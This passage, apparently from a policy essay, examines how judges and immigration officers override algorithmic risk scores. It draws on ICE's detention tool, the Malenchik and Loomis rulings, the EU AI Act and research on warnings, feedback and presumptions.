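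The difference may arise because a jury can judge a doctor against an accepted standard of care, while bail has no equally clear standard. The study's potential jurors also read a short story online, whereas in a real trial each side would bring experts to argue about the advice. The study does not measure whether doctors know how jurors would react, or whether they change their decisions because of it.

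### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to hold people while the government tries to deport them. Since 2013 it has used a national tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that rates a person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. Koulish and Evans (2020) explain in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that the tool could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond. It could also refer the case to a supervisor. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation has to give reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

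Hausman (2025) reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. He knows of no court where judges follow advice to detain so consistently, and suggests that the officers do so because they lack a judge's independence.

This is the pattern we would expect if officers feared blame. The effort of justifying a departure can't explain it, because officers had to give reasons for departing in either direction. But a preference for detention could explain it equally well, and there is good evidence that many officers had one.

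Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low risk. Their rate of disagreement rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 presidential election approached. The officers were not elected, but their union had endorsed Donald Trump, and Koulish and Calvo think some officers used their written objections to express their politics.

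Officers disagreed more often with low ratings for danger than with low ratings for flight risk. Fear of blame would explain this, since a released person who commits a violent crime causes more outrage than one who disappears. Officers also disagreed more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, which looks more like random variation.

ICE responded to the disagreement by changing the tool. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that officers overrode almost 22 percent of the tool's decisions in the first year and 7.6 percent after changes in 2014. Koulish and Calvo found 19 versions of the algorithm in their data and say that officials edited it to reduce dissent. The override rate therefore fell partly because the tool had moved closer to what officers already wanted, rather than because they had learned to trust it. Evans and Koulish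 (2020) argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove the tool's recommendations more than risk did. If so, officers who overrode the tool were not necessarily rejecting a sound prediction.

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

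The missing recommendation may not have halved releases by itself, because ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk and cut the number of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time. An officer who detained more people may have been reacting to the new recommendation or to a higher risk rating. Some of the people whom the tool now recommended detaining would previously have had their cases sent to a supervisor without any recommendation. Hausman acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the changed scores from that of the changed recommendations. Albright's study of Kentucky, where the formula for the scores stayed the same, is better evidence that a recommendation itself affects decisions.

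Political pressure is another complication. Koulish and Evans found that officers in New York began dissenting from the tool in February 2017, soon after Trump took office and months before the software changed. A gradual change in attitudes since February would not by itself cause a sudden drop in June, but an order to detain more people, issued at about the same time as the new software, could.

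Later figures show that written reasons can be a weak check. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, an account of a government inspector's report, says that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 3 percent of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector sampled 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 71 percent of them. Some of these releases may still have been right. The figures don't cover whether the people released later fled or committed crimes, so they can't show whether overriding the tool did any good.

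### Which conditions go with helpful overrides

The table compares these settings with bail on four features that might affect whether people override a tool well.

| Setting | Which errors become visible | Who is likely to take the blame | What the official sees beyond the score | Reasons owed to the person affected | Evidence on overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Bad releases, not needless detention | The judge | Details of the case, sometimes the defendant | Some, but often brief | Mostly harmful in one city, helpful from a minority of judges |
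| Child protection | Some missed dangers and some needless investigations | The worker and a supervisor | The call and the family's records | Unclear; approval comes from a supervisor | Helpful when scores were faulty |
| Hiring | Bad hires, but mostly not to the recruiter | Few people outside the firm | Interview and résumé | Usually none | Mostly harmful |
| Radiology | Often both kinds, after further tests | The doctor | Clinical history | An explanation, usually from the treating doctor | Radiologists underused good advice |
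| Immigration detention | Bad releases, not needless detention | The officer, supervisor and agency | Interview and case file | A decision based on the individual case | Unknown |

Officials in all these settings have information that the tool lacks, but that alone is clearly not enough to make their overrides better. Recruiters met the applicants and still chose worse ones than the tool recommended. The extra information seems to help most when it is a concrete fact directly relevant to the question, such as a family record that the software missed or a patient's clinical history. Impressions from an interview are much easier to misread.

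Child protection workers may also benefit from seeing more of their errors. If a hotline worker sends someone to investigate a family that turns out to be safe, the county finds out, but a court doesn't find out when it detains someone needlessly. Child protection workers can therefore learn, at least in principle, from needless investigations as well as from missed cases of harm. This feedback may not be enough, because radiologists can often find out whether a diagnosis was right and still misjudged how much weight to give the AI.

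Blame seems to affect the direction of overrides more than their quality. When immigration officers overrode a recommendation, they almost always chose detention. Recruiters, who had little public blame to fear, overrode recommendations often and with poor results. In Allegheny County, child protection workers made many risky overrides with a supervisor's approval, but no study has compared them with similar workers who didn't need approval.

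There is even less evidence that requiring officials to give people reasons improves overrides. Koulish and Evans point out that US law requires ICE to consider each person's case individually when detention is not mandatory, yet in New York it detained nearly everyone. The legal duty did not stop officers from following a blanket recommendation. None of these studies tested whether an enforced duty would work better.

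The five settings differ in many other ways, so nobody can tell which of the four features matters most. The one clear case of helpful overrides outside the courts also depended on a software fault that the county has since fixed, so it is weak evidence of how well the same workers would do against a working tool.

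## Rules on when a judge may depart, and how well they work

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin let judges use risk scores at sentencing on the understanding that judges could disregard them. A legislature may still want to forbid overrides if most of them make decisions worse.

### Scores that may inform a sentence but not decide it

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had given him a high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, companions and leisure. A second questionnaire suggested that he was dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

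Malenchik appealed, arguing that the LSI-R was unreliable and discriminatory. The transcript left it unclear how much the scores had mattered. It lacked punctuation, so the judge might have said that Malenchik's risk was high according to the scores, or that according to the scores there was a lot to work on. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence because the judge had given enough other reasons for it, including Malenchik's record and his being on probation at the time of the offence.

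Under this ruling, a score may supplement a judge's assessment but not replace it. It does not count as a reason for a harsher or milder sentence, and it should not set the total length. A judge may use it to decide how someone serves the sentence, such as how much of it to suspend or what treatment to order. An Indiana appeals court had written in 2008 that relying on such scores was an abuse of discretion. The state Supreme Court disagreed and encouraged judges to use them. It trusted judges to give the scores the right weight and did not require a warning about their limits.

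The rule in *Malenchik* applies to low scores too. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarizes a case decided the same day, in which a man convicted of child molesting complained that his judge had not treated his fairly low LSI-R score as a reason for leniency. *Malenchik* did not require her to treat it that way.

Wisconsin's court attached more conditions. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores carried a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history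 on supervision, when ruling out probation.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a formula its owner kept secret, that his score was based on a group's behaviour, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers about his record that went into the score, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

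The court's answer to the concern about group behaviour depended on judges being able to depart from the tool. It accepted that a sentence decided by COMPAS might violate a defendant's right to an individual sentence. But the state's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. A judge may therefore consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a defendant can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

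Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must carry these limits and a written warning, which the court said officials should update as research progressed. The 2016 version makes five points:

- The owner has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
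- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Two justices wanted to go further. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that lawyers had been unable to explain COMPAS at the hearing, and that her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made it, although the court "needed all the help it could get".

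Both courts were protecting a defendant's right to a decision about his own case and a judge's right to pursue aims of sentencing beyond those a risk score serves. Neither examined whether judges override scores wisely. The Wisconsin court pointed out that COMPAS does not address retribution or deterrence. Showing mercy to a young defendant with a high score is therefore part of a sentencing judge's job, though less clearly part of a bail judge's.

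### Human oversight under European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if they help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Courts that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

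No court has to comply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for AI systems used in courts. (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives a later date, August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.) It is also unclear whether a short points-based checklist like the PSA would count as AI under the Act.

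The Act protects a judge's ability to override a system's recommendation without specifying when she should. It contains a warning about trusting a system too much, whereas the American evidence shows that judges often depart from recommendations, mostly without improving predictions.

### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. *Malenchik* and *Loomis* belong with the 14. Green argues that all these policies assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research suggests they can't. People reject good advice and accept bad, and explanations can make them trust an algorithm more even when it is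 wrong.

His second complaint is that the promise of oversight makes bad tools look safe. Officials who bought a faulty system can blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

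Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to give a judge a score that may only confirm what she has already decided.

The Wisconsin rule is easier to defend against this criticism than the court's application of it. A defendant's record may justify either weekly or monthly meetings with a probation officer, and a judge could use a score to choose between them while still having independent reasons for her choice. But the court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the score had made no difference, and people are bad at recognizing what influenced them.

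The best reply to Green is that judges need discretion for more than correcting a tool's errors. They have to hear the defendant, apply rules of law that no score covers and, at sentencing, decide what the defendant deserves. They need the power to depart for those purposes even if their departures don't improve predictions. Some people can also catch errors. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers did, and a minority of bail judges did better than their tool.

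This reply justifies leaving the decision to the judge, but not giving her a poor tool. Green does not want governments to replace the human with an algorithm either. But he argues convincingly that a court that doubts a score's accuracy should have someone test the score instead of relying on a warning to the judge.

He proposes that an agency publish evidence that a tool improves people's decisions before using it. The agency would run experiments first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Under that rule, Dane County would have had to wait for the results of its trial before printing the PSA for every eligible defendant, and those results would have given it little reason to start. But few counties can afford a trial lasting two and a half years. The rule also holds a new tool to a higher standard of proof than anyone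 has applied to unaided judges, whose errors can be just as serious.

### What different rules assume about judges

A court that keeps its algorithmic tool can still influence when judges depart from the tool's recommendations. The available rules are based on different beliefs about why judges depart.

| Rule | Explanation of overrides it assumes | Effect on accountability | Effect on judicial independence |
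|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption in favour of the recommendation | Error, or aims the legislature rejects | Whoever sets the cut-off answers for more of the results | Reduced |
| Written reasons | Noise, or motives a judge would not put in writing | Other courts can review departures | Mostly preserved |
| Warnings about the tool | None; warnings are for judges who trust it too much | Little change | Preserved |
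| Feedback on a judge's record | Errors that judges never find out about | Depends on who sees the figures | At risk if the figures affect a judge's career |
| Better information for the tool | Private information | More inputs make a score harder to explain | Preserved, but staff who enter the facts gain influence |
| More discretion for judges with a good record | Private information that only some judges use well | Judges answer to whoever measures them | Greater for some judges than for others |

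### Presumptions

Under a presumption, a judge must follow the recommendation unless she finds a reason to depart that the law accepts. Advice is easier to ignore. Garrett and Monahan found that in 2016 only 42 percent of the people whom Virginia's advisory tool rated low risk received the alternative sentence it was meant to encourage.

A rough estimate from the mid-Atlantic city's figures is that a binding rule would lower the misconduct rate among released people by about 2.5 percentage points. The weaker judges decided about four-fifths of the cases, and misconduct among the people they released was 3.5 points higher than under the tool, so making them follow its ranking would lower the city's rate by about 2.8 points (0.8 × 3.5). The stronger judges' rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, so binding them too would raise the city's rate by about 0.3 points. This assumes that each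 judge would release as many people as before, but a real presumption would also impose the county's cut-off. If the cut-off were badly chosen, as Dane County's may have been, the presumption would lead judges in every courtroom to repeat the mistake.

A presumption that judges can rebut discourages good departures as well as bad ones. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, suppose a judge considers a failed release five times as bad as a needless jailing, and the effort of any departure half as bad as a needless jailing. Without advice, she releases people whose risk is below 17 percent. Her limit rises to 25 percent when the tool recommends release and falls to 8 percent when it recommends detention. If the tool recommends detaining a man whose risk she correctly puts at 12 percent, she will now jail him to avoid the effort of departing. A state that mainly wants fewer people in jail could avoid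 this by applying the presumption only to recommendations for release.

No study has tested a true presumption for bail. Kentucky's rule that judges give a brief reason for requiring money bail comes closest. Releases rose after the state's 2011 law, but much of that increase later disappeared. A stronger rule might work better on judges who fear blame, because they could say the law left them no choice, but judges who resent being steered might look for ways around it.

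A sentencing presumption based on a score alone would probably be unconstitutional in Wisconsin. Indiana's legislature might have more freedom, since the court in *Malenchik* relied heavily on the state's sentencing statutes.

### Written reasons

Kentucky requires judges to explain why they departed from a recommendation, which makes following it easier. Wisconsin requires judges who cite COMPAS to explain why the sentence is right apart from the score, so following the score is not enough. Kentucky's rule suits a legislature that trusts the tool more than the judge, while Wisconsin's suits one that worries judges will use the score in place of their own reasons.

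Having to write down a reason might stop a judge from acting on a passing impression, and it gives a higher court something to review. The requirement does little if any phrase is accepted, as with Kentucky's "flight risk" and many of the immigration officers' written reasons. Illinois judges started giving reasons for every detention decision after the 2023 reform, but the reform changed so much else that nobody can tell whether giving reasons affected who went to jail. Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

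Writing good reasons also takes time. Garrett and Monahan note that a federal appeals court refused to make Harris County's judges explain their bail decisions in writing, because that would mean 50,000 opinions a year. At ten minutes each, the opinions would take more than 8,000 hours a year, about the working time of four full-time employees. Requiring reasons only when a judge detains a low-scoring defendant would take much less time and would cover the cases where a mistake is hardest to discover.

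### Warnings

The Wisconsin warning is one of the few such measures that researchers have tested directly. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021, *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*) asked 878 Americans with jury experience to consider fifty past cases whose outcomes were known. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed people's estimates of a defendant's risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also didn't make people better at identifying who would reoffend within two years.

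Putting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Only a combination of learning the outcomes, earning money for being right and seeing strong graphical warnings clearly changed participants' decisions. They followed the advice less often, but mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

Judges might respond differently, because they know more law than jurors do and Wisconsin's warning concerns sentencing rather than bail. But a judge who sees the same five points in every report may soon stop reading them. The most likely reason for the failure also applies to judges: a general warning doesn't help them work out which scores are wrong. The warning could even give a judge who fears blame an excuse to depart, since she can cite the Supreme Court's own doubts about the tool.

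### Feedback on a judge's own record

Laboratory evidence suggests that giving bail judges feedback on their mistakes, which they rarely get, may not make them depart from algorithmic advice less often. In the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, neither feedback nor payment for accuracy made lay participants follow the advice more often. Paying them to follow it did, but a court could not pay its judges to do so.

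A court would also need years of cases to measure an individual judge's performance reliably. In the mid-Atlantic city, the average judge decided about 610 cases in three and a half years and released roughly 510 people. At a misconduct rate near 16 percent, chance alone creates a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the tool. The judge would need about 900 releases, or six years of cases, to reduce the margin to the size of that gap, even if the court knew exactly how the tool would have performed.

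Feedback about a judge's habits could be useful sooner, because a court can pool all its judges' cases to find which facts predict misconduct. It could tell a judge that she jails people with out-of-state addresses more often than her colleagues do, and that such addresses are a weak sign of risk. This would help only if she is misjudging the risk. If she jails them because she fears bad press, she may already know that most of them would return to court.

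A private report on a judge's decisions lets her learn from them without embarrassment. A public table of crimes committed by people she released would give her opponents campaign material, and it would leave out everyone she jailed needlessly. A court that publishes such figures should also show how many defendants with low risk scores each judge detained. Even then, judges who see the figures as surveillance may start to avoid the tool.

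### Better information, and sometimes no advice

If judges depart because they have information the tool doesn't use, the court could add that information to the tool. For example, the judge Esthappan calls Garcia thought the scores didn't account for weapons. A court could record whether police found a gun and check whether that predicts misconduct. Judging by the machine learning model in the mid-Atlantic city, a better formula alone would add little, so any larger gain would have to come from new information.

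Some of those facts will be hard to record consistently. Virginia's pretrial officers, for example, could not agree on what counts as having a job. Adding questions about a defendant's attitude or family would give the people who fill in the form more power over his score and make the score harder for him to dispute. Telling judges more about how the tool works is a separate proposal, but the judges who received such explanations from Yacoby and colleagues mostly ignored them.

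The tool could also withhold advice when it is unlikely to help, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest. Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) presents a system that advises people only when it predicts the advice will improve their decision. In a large experiment, it improved decisions more than constant advice did. The possible gain in court looks small, because in Dane County even giving advice in just the best-chosen cases would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point. Selective advice also creates a new fairness problem, because a defendant may lose a release recommendation that his lawyer could have used to argue for release.

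### More discretion for judges who use it well

A court could bind most judges to the recommendation and let those with a record of sound overrides depart freely. The lasting differences between judges in the mid-Atlantic city make this attractive, but nobody appears to have tried it. Because feedback on overrides accumulates slowly, many judges would finish a term before the court could tell whether they had earned the extra freedom.

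The court would also have to compare judges who release similar numbers of people, or a judge could improve her record by jailing more people. Even then, a comparison that counted only reoffending would penalise a sentencing judge for lawful mercy. Judges' powers would depend on statistics that a court administrator compiles, and two defendants with identical cases would face different rules if the rota assigned them to judges with different powers.

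Those last problems would disappear if the court varied the rule by the kind of fact instead of by the judge. Every judge could depart freely based on facts that past cases have shown to predict misconduct, but would have to give a fuller explanation for departing based on other facts, such as an out-of-state address. To list the predictive facts, researchers would first have to find out what the better judges are noticing, which the data from the mid-Atlantic city mostly did not show.
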